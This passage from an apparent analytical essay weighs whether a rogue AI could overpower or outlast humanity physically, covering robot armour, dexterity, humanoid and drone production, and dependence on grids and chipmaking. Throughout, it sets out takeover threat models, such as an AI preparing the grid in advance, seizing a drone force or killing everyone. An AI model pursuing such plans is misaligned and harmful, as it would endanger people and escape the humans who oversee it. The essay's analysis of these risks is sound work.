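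Larger machines carry armour more easily, because weight grows with the cube of length and surface only with the square. Scaled up to five times its height, Atlas would weigh about 11 tonnes and its 25 mm of steel armour about 10 tonnes. At that size, it would be an armoured vehicle more than nine metres tall and couldn't follow anyone indoors. Soldiers also destroy tanks several times heavier with missiles they carry by hand.

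No metal can be unbreakable, because the strength of any solid depends on the bonds between its atoms. Flawless crystals of iron are several times stronger than armour steel, so future materials could be considerably stronger than today's, but a powerful enough weapon could still break them. Physics therefore rules out a robot that no weapon could destroy, but it allows robots to become much tougher.

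Armour can't cover the whole robot. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom (independent ways its parts can move), and moving parts need gaps. Its cameras need a clear view, which paint could block, and the touch sensors in its fingers have to be at the surface to work.

Heat also makes it hard to seal a robot in steel. Almost all the electricity the robot uses ends up as heat. In still air, 2 square metres of surface loses roughly 20 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air, so a machine using 1 kilowatt would settle about 50 degrees above its surroundings. On a 30 °C day the outside would reach 80 °C and the inside would be hotter. Lithium-ion batteries deteriorate quickly above about 60 °C. Atlas is rated for air temperatures up to 40 °C, and the H2 relies on air cooling, which requires openings. Nine plutonium generators would heat the same surface to more than 300 °C, and anyone with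 a thermal camera could find the robot from far away.

### Strength and falls

The Terminator's strength is the easiest part of its specification to match. In August 2026 a Unitree robot beat the human record for the standing vertical jump, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). An industry insider told Yicai that such bursts of power require keeping the battery from overheating. Zhou Di, an engineer at China's science ministry, partly attributed the jump to the robot's light body, an advantage it would lose if it carried a few hundred kilograms of steel. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they are usually bolted to a factory floor and run on mains power. Atlas, which carries its own battery, can briefly lift 50 kg, as many people can.

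Walking on two legs adds a risk of falling. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, writes that people walk on springy legs that recycle energy through their tendons. Humanoids, he says, have stiff legs and stay upright by pumping in energy from powerful motors. If the robot falls anyway, that energy swings its metal legs into whatever is nearby.

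Humanoid robots become more dangerous as they get larger, even if small ones seem safe. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. A fall involves sixteen times the energy, because the body also drops from twice the height. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Unitree also asks buyers of the H2 to keep a safe distance.

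This makes a humanoid dangerous to people nearby, but no harder to stop. A two-legged robot can fall over if it loses power or someone trips it. Brooks expects most future "humanoids" to have wheels.

### Hands

A robot needs little dexterity to kill, since its makers can fix a weapon to its arm. But a robot that had to last 120 years on its own would have to repair itself, which takes much more dexterity.

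Brooks thinks today's humanoids will not learn that kind of dexterity, mainly because they lack a sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

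Companies such as Figure and Tesla have been training robots largely on videos of people at work, which contain no record of touch. They hope to repeat the success of language models, which learned from huge amounts of text. Brooks replies that earlier successes of machine learning depended on careful preparation of the data. Speech recognition, for example, uses signal processing that engineers developed for telephone networks. Nobody has comparable technology for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. He also says that no jointed robot fingers have been strong and durable enough for industrial work, where the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

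Brooks's readers raised two good objections. One reader cited a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that factory work demands more, such as finding an object by feel in a place the worker can't see. Another reader recalled that sceptics once said machines could not master language without experience of the things words refer to. That prediction failed, though the reader noted that there is no internet-sized collection of data about handling objects.

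Brooks had not changed his mind by February 2026, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his view that humanoids as all-purpose assistants were "pure fantasy thinking". He has a commercial interest in the question because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, though the humanoid makers have a much larger one.

The hardware has improved since he wrote. Unitree now offers a version of the H2 with touch-sensitive, five-fingered hands that each have 22 powered movements. According to Notebookcheck, Figure claims that the Figure 03's fingertips can detect three grams of pressure, about the weight of a paperclip. Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palms. These specifications answer the complaint that humanoids have no sense of touch, but they don't show that a robot can use touch to light a match.

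Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots have lacked a good enough mind, not good enough hands. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Human operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Both devices can do skilled work when a person controls them. Binder adds that AI systems can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

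The laundry is weaker evidence than it looks. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, whom he quotes, had already accepted that robots could fold towels, because the task needs little force and a precision of only one to three centimetres. Holson's harder tests include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button. The prostheses are better evidence, because they show how much a capable mind can do with a crude hand. Brooks may be right that current training methods will not produce human dexterity, and Binder may also be right that much physical work doesn't require it.

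Designers can also make repairs easier. Atlas consists of modules that its owners can replace on site, and The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that all its limbs come off and go back on within minutes. Changing an arm is far less delicate than rebuilding an elbow joint, though the robot would still need a supply of spare arms.

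### Wear and repair

Even a robot that nobody attacks will eventually wear out. In Asterisk's interview, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks self-sufficient AI is decades away if it ever comes, compares the human body with a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. The body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee doesn't think anyone knows how to manufacture something similar, though his figures for the prototype are illustrative. Neither Boston Dynamics nor Unitree gives a mean time between failures in its specifications. Unitree's warranty on the H2 lasts 8 or 12 months, depending on the version, but that is a commercial decision and only a weak guide to how long the robot will work.

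If failures occur at random at a constant rate, a robot would need a mean time between failures of 173 years (120 / ln 2) to have an even chance of lasting 120 years without repair. If it had 56 joints, as Atlas does, and the failure of any one would disable it, each joint would need a mean time between failures of nearly 10,000 years. Real joints also wear out, so their chance of failure rises with age. Spare joints, or a body that could keep moving with some joints broken, would lower the requirement, but it would still be hard to meet.

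Some machines last for decades without a mechanic. NASA launched the two Voyager spacecraft in 1977, and they were still sending back data more than forty years later. But their generators have no moving parts, and they coast through empty space, where they don't have to walk or lift anything. Living bodies show that physics permits machines that repair themselves, but those bodies are still easy to kill.

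Repair changes the result. A robot that broke down once a week and took eight hours to fix would still be available 95% of the time, provided that somebody or something had the parts and could fit them. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. He doubts that AI could be self-sufficient because he thinks it would need far more bodies than that.

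The sceptics are right that a single robot can't be made unkillable. Physics rules out a machine that no weapon could destroy, and present engineering can't produce a human-sized robot that would withstand a heavy machine gun or run for 120 years without supplies. But few military machines have ever met such a standard, and armies now use small drones that they expect to lose. Armouring one Atlas would take 390 kg of steel, the weight of four more Atlases, so a designer who wanted to win a fight might do better to build the extra robots. Destroying one of them would not destroy its skills either. Boston Dynamics advertises that once one Atlas learns a task, its owner can deploy that task across the entire fleet.

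## How many robots and armed drones can be built today

The third claim is that factories cannot supply enough machines for a takeover by force. For humanoid robots, that is true today. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). By comparison, the world's armed forces have about 27 million people on active duty. But humanoid production is growing several-fold a year, and factories already make millions of much simpler fighting machines.

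### Counting humanoids

The research firm Omdia estimated that more than 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint's figure was 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

Counts for the first half of 2026 differ much more. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Its competitor IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Two Chinese industry bodies give higher numbers even though they count only Chinese robots. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 gives over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot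 shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

One likely reason is that people define "humanoid" differently. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). This total excludes robots with a human-like upper body on wheels, but Counterpoint's ranking of humanoid makers includes Galbot, whose S1 has two arms and wheels.

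Companies can also count a robot when they build it, ship it or record the sale. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 sales, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Omdia first estimated the company's shipments that year at 4,200, as CGTN (2026) reported in January.

The figure of 40,000 is hard to assess because the committee did not disclose how it counted. The two lowest estimates, from Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global, have different totals but rank the same five makers in the same order, and both give Unitree 31% of the market. Their totals differ by 2,900 robots, and about 2,400 of that difference comes from their counts for AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest makers. A range of 19,000 to 25,000 therefore seems the safest estimate. If the true number were 40,000, the industry would be about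 one doubling further ahead.

China dominates the humanoid market by every count. Its makers ship 95% to 97% of the world's humanoids, and its customers buy more than 85% of them, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. AgiBot alone had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

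Most of these robots do not do industrial work. Counterpoint found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and producing training data. About 19% served customers or guided visitors, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Smart Analytics Global puts the share for industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because it counts paid performances as commercial. Infox.ru reports that AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year, and that factory and warehouse projects are still mostly experimental.

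Factories have far more robots of other kinds. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and almost 4.7 million in use. Most are fixed arms, which would be useful for making weapons but can't move from place to place.

### Tesla's 20,000 a week

Tesla's production line for Optimus robots in Fremont, California, is designed to reach 20,000 robots a week, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it would take at least another year to get there, as Lambert reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). In October 2026 TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* carried a headline about Optimus production ramping up "to hit 20,000 robots a week", which is the line's planned capacity, not its current output. At that rate Tesla would match the world's third-quarter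 shipments in under six days.

*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla was actually building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August, up from a few dozen in the second quarter. If that means 500, the line has to speed up fortyfold, to about 20,000 a week. Managers aimed for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla uses most of the robots itself, for testing and to collect training data, and they are not yet the version it plans to sell.

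Tesla's targets deserve some scepticism. Electrek reports that Musk said in January 2025 that the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, then admitted a year later that none were doing useful work. Omdia put Tesla's 2025 shipments at no more than a few hundred. But Tesla built 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, or about 36,000 a week (Tesla, 2026), so building 20,000 much smaller machines a week would not be unprecedented in manufacturing.

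### What one humanoid is made of

The difficulty in building humanoid robots is in a few specialised parts, not in bulk materials. A hundred million robots of 70 kg each would weigh 7 million tonnes. The world makes about 90 million cars and other motor vehicles a year, which weigh 135 million tonnes at 1.5 tonnes each, so making a hundred million robots a year would take only about a twentieth as much material by weight.

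Magnets are one constraint on how many robots can be built. Nearly every robot joint has an electric motor, and the strongest magnets for small motors contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium to help the magnets withstand heat. Estimates of the magnets needed per humanoid vary, but 3 kg is a reasonable assumption, somewhat more than an electric car uses. The world makes roughly 250,000 tonnes of these magnets a year.

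| Humanoids built per year | Magnets needed at 3 kg each | Share of present world output |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150 tonnes | 0.06% |
| 1 million | 3,000 tonnes | 1.2% |
| 100 million | 300,000 tonnes | 120% |

At present numbers, robots therefore hardly affect the magnet market. Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but the supply of magnets is politically vulnerable because China makes over 90% of them, according to the IEA. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for about a week. Musk said the controls had also affected Optimus, and that China wanted an assurance that Tesla would not use the magnets for military purposes. China announced wider controls in October 2025 and suspended them a month later for a year, under a truce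 with the United States.

Such controls can delay an American robot maker for months. They limit world production much less, because nearly all humanoids come from Chinese factories that buy their magnets in China. Engineers can also design motors without rare earths, though such motors are usually heavier for the same strength.

Precision screws and gears are probably the tightest constraint. Tesla's design uses planetary roller screws to move some of the limbs. In these, threaded rollers between a screw and a nut turn a motor's rotation into a strong, straight push. Rotating joints need compact gearboxes with almost no play. Makers have to grind these parts very accurately on specialised machines. Ordinary cars contain few of them, so the car industry has little spare capacity for making them, although car suppliers such as Schaeffler have begun to make them for robots. A million robots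 with as many joints as Atlas would need 56 million joint drives.

Musk told investors that "With Optimus, there is no supply chain", according to the transcript on AllMind. A carmaker can buy windscreens and wheels from existing suppliers, but Tesla has had to develop almost every part of the robot itself or find somebody to make it. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the scarcest one limits how fast Tesla can build the robot. CFi.CN's *特斯拉Optimus新消息* (2026) describes the resulting production problems. Workers still manually assemble the hand and forearm from more than a hundred screws and other small pieces. Fixtures on the line do not always hold parts in the right place. Some suppliers that made good prototypes have struggled to produce the same part in volume.

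Batteries are not a serious obstacle. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Tesla deployed 13.7 gigawatt-hours of stationary batteries, enough for about six million robots with the Figure 03's 2.3 kWh pack. Batteries can still run short, and in its second-quarter update Tesla named battery packs as the main limit on increasing its car production. But a company facing a shortage could build one fewer typical electric car and have enough battery capacity for 26 of these robots.

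A robot needs only one or two powerful processors, but it may need a lot of memory. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has 128 gigabytes. A hundred million of them would use as much memory as 1.6 billion phones with 8 gigabytes each, which is more phones than the industry sells in a year. Robot makers would also be competing for memory with AI data centres, which have already made it scarce.

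These engineering limits make it very unlikely that the number of robots could jump from tens of thousands to tens of millions within a year or two, because somebody would first have to build the grinding machines, magnet plants and memory factories.

### Eleven doublings

A hundred million humanoids a year would be slightly more than the world's current output of motor vehicles. For a military comparison, planners have long used a rough rule that holding down a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 164 million for the world's 8.2 billion people.

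Counterpoint expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. Getting from there to 100 million means growing 2,000-fold, and

log₂(100,000,000 / 50,000) ≈ 11,

so it takes 11 doublings. If output doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in 2037, and factories would have built about 200 million robots by then.

How long 11 doublings take depends on the assumed growth rate. Counterpoint reports growth of nearly 300% for the first half of 2026, which means nearly four times as many robots as a year before. It forecasts growth of 210% for the whole year, or 3.1 times as many. The table also includes the growth rate implied by Smart Analytics Global's forecasts of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, and the growth rate of electric car sales, which rose from about 120,000 in 2012 to 17 million in 2024.

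| Growth rate | Multiple per year | Doubling time | Years from 50,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, first half of 2026 | 5.3 | 5 months | 4.5 |
| Counterpoint, first half of 2026 | 4 | 6 months | 5.5 |
| Counterpoint, whole of 2026 | 3.1 | 7 months | 6.7 |
| One doubling a year | 2 | 12 months | 11 |
| Smart Analytics Global, 2026–2030 | 1.7 | 16 months | 14 |
| Electric cars, 2012–2024 | 1.5 | 20 months | 18 |

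The fastest growth rates are the least likely to last. Growth from a tiny base is easy, since a company can double its output by renting another building. There are already signs of slowing. If shipments in the fourth quarter of 2026 only match the third, the second-half total will be about three times that of a year earlier, down from four times in the first half.

Electric cars are a useful comparison because they also needed new factories for motors and batteries. Even with heavy government subsidies, their annual numbers took twelve years to double seven times. At a similar pace, humanoids would reach 100 million a year in the mid-2040s.

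Forecasters have also been too cautious. In early June 2026, Morgan Stanley expected China to sell about 28,000 humanoids that year. By 1 July it had raised its forecast to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

A lack of demand could most easily break the trend. Amusement parks and university laboratories can't absorb a hundred million robots, so factories, shops and homes would have to buy them, which depends on whether the robots become useful. CFi.CN reports that today's Optimus relies on training for particular tasks and can behave unpredictably outside them. Musk says that the robot must not wear out after a month of use. If buyers found that their robots needed constant supervision and repair, orders could collapse just as new factories opened. But at least one potential customer is very large. Infox.ru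 reports that Toyota plans to put 400,000 humanoids to work in its plants, eight times the world's expected output for 2026.

Cost could also limit production. Smart Analytics Global expects revenue of $1.6 billion from 60,000 robots, or about $27,000 each. At that price, a hundred million robots a year would cost $2.7 trillion, roughly what the world spends on new cars annually. Buyers would spend that much only if the robots were at least as useful to them as cars. Mass production should lower the price, making that many robots easier to afford.

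Governments could push growth above or below the trend. A government that feared robots could restrict them, as China has restricted magnets, while one preparing for war could order millions regardless of their commercial value. All these growth rates are also based on the assumption that people still do most of the factory work, and growth could be faster if machines replaced all human labour.

The claim about numbers holds for humanoids now and probably for the rest of this decade. It gets weaker through the 2030s, and it is consistent with predictions of a catastrophe after that.

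### Why numbers can replace toughness

The number of humanoids that industry can build is a poor measure of how many fighting machines it can supply. Armour for one Atlas robot would weigh as much as four more Atlases, and a simple model of combat gives a rough estimate of the extra robots' military value.

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the model during the First World War. Suppose that A machines fight B machines, that each machine in the first force destroys opponents at a rate a, and that each machine in the second does so at a rate b. Then

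dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. The first force wins if aA² is larger than bB², so a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its machines and to the square of their number. One armoured Atlas would have to be 25 times as hard to destroy as an unarmoured one to be an even match for five of them.

The model assumes that every machine can fire at any opponent from the start, which is not true in a narrow street. And if the armour stops the weapon completely, a is zero and outnumbering the opponent does not help. Numbers can help against tanks because soldiers, and now small drones, carry weapons that can destroy them.

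### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. In March 2025 it announced plans to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year, which are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The budget was about $2.6 billion, or about $580 per drone. Officials have since set a target of more than seven million drones for 2026. The 2025 plan alone was for about 280 times Counterpoint's figure for all the humanoid robots in the world that year, even though Ukraine's economy is smaller than that of many American states.

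Armies use these drones like ammunition. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. An army would need to launch 2.5 to 5 drones for each one that arrived, costing about $1,500 to $2,900. A modern tank costs several million dollars. Even if it took twenty arrivals to destroy one, the attacker would spend less than $60,000. Watling and Reynolds also found that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

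Many of the failures come from jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the radio link between the drone and its pilot. Both armies have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long. Nobody can jam the cable, but it can snag or break.

Another response is to let the drone's computer steer for the last part of the flight, once a pilot has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. She also found that fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a person's approval, were not yet in regular use on the battlefield. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to develop them, because a drone that doesn't need a radio link can keep working when radio signals are jammed.

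Ground robots are fewer and slower than aerial drones, and they mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but their use is rising fast. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only ground robots and drones. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, about 240 a day. He also said that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only unmanned machines and without losing a soldier.

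Unmanned drones still need people to operate them. A drone team usually has a pilot, someone who watches the area through another drone, and someone who prepares the aircraft. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones smuggled deep into Russia in lorries. Zelensky said the drones had a corresponding number of operators, and the preparations took a year and a half.

Software is reducing the number of people needed to operate drones. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Ukrainian units using a program from the company Swarmer that lets several drones coordinate an attack among themselves. A typical mission used three drones and three people instead of nine. That is still one person per drone, not counting the people who build and deliver them. Ukraine's factories also depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. To use such a force,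 a rogue AI would have to take over an organisation full of people, persuade it to cooperate, or wait until the force needed far fewer people.

### The Slaughterbots dispute

In November 2017, the short film *Slaughterbots* brought the idea of small, cheap killing machines to a wide audience. The film, made by the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shows palm-sized drones that recognise people's faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. Unlike the Terminator, each drone would be easy to break. A salesman boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city, and unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

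Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, replied a month later in *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that people could build something like the film's drones, but he thought four further assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful: that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could coordinate attacks on such a scale. A small drone can't get through a wall or even a decent net, and armies were already developing jammers and other ways to stop larger ones.

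Russell and three colleagues answered that Scharre was too confident about defences. They also stressed that autonomous weapons can be scaled up in a way that rifles can't, because each rifle needs a person to fire it.

The war has since tested parts of both arguments. Scharre was right that defenders adapt. Ukrainians have hung nets over roads near the front, and both sides fit cages to their vehicles. On 7 September 2025 Russia launched 810 long-range drones and decoys in one night, and Ukraine's air force said it stopped 747 of them, or 92%. But the other 63 got through, and an attacker that can afford more drones can make up for a high interception rate. Ukraine also had years to learn and a whole country on alert, which a city in peacetime would not have.

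Governments have begun to make small armed drones by the million, though for use on the battlefield and not for massacres of civilians. Terrorists have nothing comparable, which supports Scharre's view that the scale in the film requires a state, or something with a state's factories and supply lines. This is less reassuring if a state has already connected an AI to its weapons.

Present drones are far from being able to cause extinction. If Ukraine fired 4.5 million drones in a year, 20% reached their targets, and each of those killed one person, 900,000 people would die. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, nearly eighty times as many. Most of the drones also run out of battery in under an hour and have to be launched within a few tens of kilometres of the target. A force that size could defeat an army or terrorise a government, but it could not find and kill everyone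 on Earth.

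## Whether AI could keep running without people

The fourth claim is that AI depends on human labour, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working too. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that the AI could lose too, because with everyone dead, power stations would stop, broken parts would stay broken and nobody would make new chips. The group concluded that murdering all humans would be suicide for an AI starting from something like today's society.

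An AI's dependence on people gives it a reason to wait before killing them only if it has long-term goals, since otherwise it has no reason to care whether it still exists in ten years. AI Impacts accepts this, but points out that the usual case for expecting an AI to kill everyone also assumes long-term goals. An AI without them has less reason to gather resources or remove the people in its way. Some people commit murder-suicide, and AI Impacts thinks an AI might too, though it considers this the smaller problem. A reckless AI could also overestimate its own abilities and destroy itself by mistake, so its dependence on people would not protect them.

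### What would fail, and when

Electricity would fail first. Una, an engineer with long experience of power station control rooms, estimated how long each type of plant in the United States and Canada would run after suddenly losing all its staff. The estimates appear in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, written for the newspaper column The Straight Dope. The table combines them with National Geographic's figure for diesel generators, AI Impacts' figure for chips, and rough general figures for cooling and solar panels.

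| What the AI needs | How long it lasts without people |
|---|---|
| Server cooling, once its power fails | minutes at most |
| Coal-fired power stations | many stop within 12–18 hours |
| The North American grid as a whole | mostly dark within 24 hours |
| Diesel backup generators | 1–2 days |
| Gas pressure in the pipelines | 1–3 days |
| Nuclear power stations | a few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric power stations | days or weeks |
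| AI chips | 5–7 years |
| Solar panels | 25–30 years |

Without people, coal plants stop early because the bunkers that feed their burners hold between 8 and a little over 24 hours of fuel, and someone on a bulldozer has to refill them from the pile outside. Operators also have to respond to a control room alarm every one to three hours. The grid fails sooner than most of its plants because supply must always match demand, so losing some plants can bring down others. In August 2003 a blackout shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though operators were trying to contain it.

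Una called the 24-hour figure a guess, and it dates from the mid-2000s, when coal supplied half of American electricity. Coal now supplies about a sixth and gas roughly two fifths, so the pipelines matter more than they did. The estimate also assumes that nobody is in the control room, but much of an operator's work is reading instruments and sending commands, which software could do. Una thought that, with advance warning, operators could split the grid into separate islands, cut off most customers and switch off non-critical alarms. Nuclear plants could then run for perhaps a year, and hydroelectric plants until some essential part wore out. An AI that planned a catastrophe could make the same preparations. In 2003, one such island in western New York kept nearly 6,000 megawatts running, more than four times what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw.

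Software can't haul coal or replace a burnt-out transformer. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* describes how a shortage of workers could bring down a grid in a severe pandemic. Utilities lose staff and can't repair storm damage quickly, so small blackouts accumulate until power stations shut down to prevent damage, and too few workers remain to restart them. Water supply, telephones and the extraction of oil and gas then fail. Without these, nobody can deliver the spare parts that the grid needs to recover. Nobody knows exactly how many absences would start such a collapse. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* lists as a question for future research how many employees a utility can lose before it can no longer do critical work.

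Data centres have their own generators, but according to National Geographic, backup diesels fail 40% of the time and usually have fuel for a day or less. Cooling fails along with the power. A current AI rack draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so if the coolant stopped flowing and the chips kept working, the rack as a whole would warm by roughly 10 °C a minute. The chips would heat up much faster and have to shut down almost at once.

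Even if the power stayed on, hardware would fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software can restart a job on spare machines, but eventually someone has to replace the failed parts.

After some years the AI would need new chips, which are much harder to supply than electricity. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from one company in Taiwan, TSMC. Two mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. AI Impacts stresses that each step has only a few key suppliers, scattered around the world. People crew the ships and drive the lorries that carry materials between them. Much of the knowledge exists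 only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

### Closure

Since the 1940s, engineers have studied the more general question of whether a set of machines could make all its own parts. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate of itself. It then copies its tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

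Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, recount an old objection to a self-reproducing machine. It would need a complete description of itself, which, as part of the machine, would also have to be described, and so on forever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this regress by following a tape of instructions to build the new body and then copying the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. He later proved that self-reproduction is logically possible in a simplified world, a grid of cells that each have 29 possible states.

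The proof leaves out an engineering problem. Von Neumann's machine is supplied with complicated parts, but a real one would have to make them from raw materials. Closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that a system can make. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide the problem into matter, energy and information. The system has to process all the materials it needs, generate enough power and control every step, and do all of this fast enough.

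In 1980, a team at a NASA summer study tried to design such a system for the Moon. Its "seed" factory would weigh 100 tons, measure 120 metres across and draw 1.7 megawatts from a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig up soil and pave the site with melted rock. Inside, the factory would extract chemical elements, turn them into parts and assemble the parts into more machinery, reproducing its own mass in a year.

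The team had little basis for some of these numbers. Freitas and Zachary say they chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could carry roughly that much to the Moon, and they chose the one-year replication time for similar reasons. They call their component values crude estimates.

The study's calculation of material closure is more informative. For each element n, the amount of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery is

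Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil and Eₙ is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 93%. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains. If half of the machinery were iron, the factory would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that was 1% copper would need about 750 kg. A factory that processed less would be short of copper even if it had plenty of iron.

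The team applied this to three possible recipes for the machinery.

| Composition of the machinery | Elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average American use of non-fuel minerals | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry, in more detail | 84 | 2,984 kg |

With any of the three recipes, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough to reach 90% closure. The team concluded that the factory would have to process 10 to 1,000 times as much material for the last few per cent. Designers can reduce that amount by avoiding rare elements, which is how the team got its own design down to 45 kg.

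Manufacturing makes the last few per cent hard for another reason. To fill a gap, designers add a machine that makes the missing part, but that machine contains parts of its own. If each kind of part requires on average r new kinds, a factory that starts with N kinds ends up needing

N / (1 − r).

With r at 0.5 the list doubles, with r at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and with r at 1 or more it never ends. Chips are a bad case because the machines that make them are elaborate and have few other uses. Earlier studies of factories in space settled for 90% to 96% closure. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and were mostly light items such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. In one such design, described by the National Space Society, 143,000 tons of material come from the Moon and 4,900 tons from Earth, of which about 4,200 tons are electronic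 parts.

The 1980 team aimed for full closure, including chips. Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the team allotted 7 of the seed's 100 tons to a chip factory. That may have been optimistic even for the chips of 1980. Today, one of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines weighs well over 100 tons.

In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues call nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure for this reason. But they also show that a system with nearly full closure can't keep growing without imports. A 100-ton factory with 95% closure needs 5 tons of imports for each copy. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024 and use more than 5,000 tons of imports.

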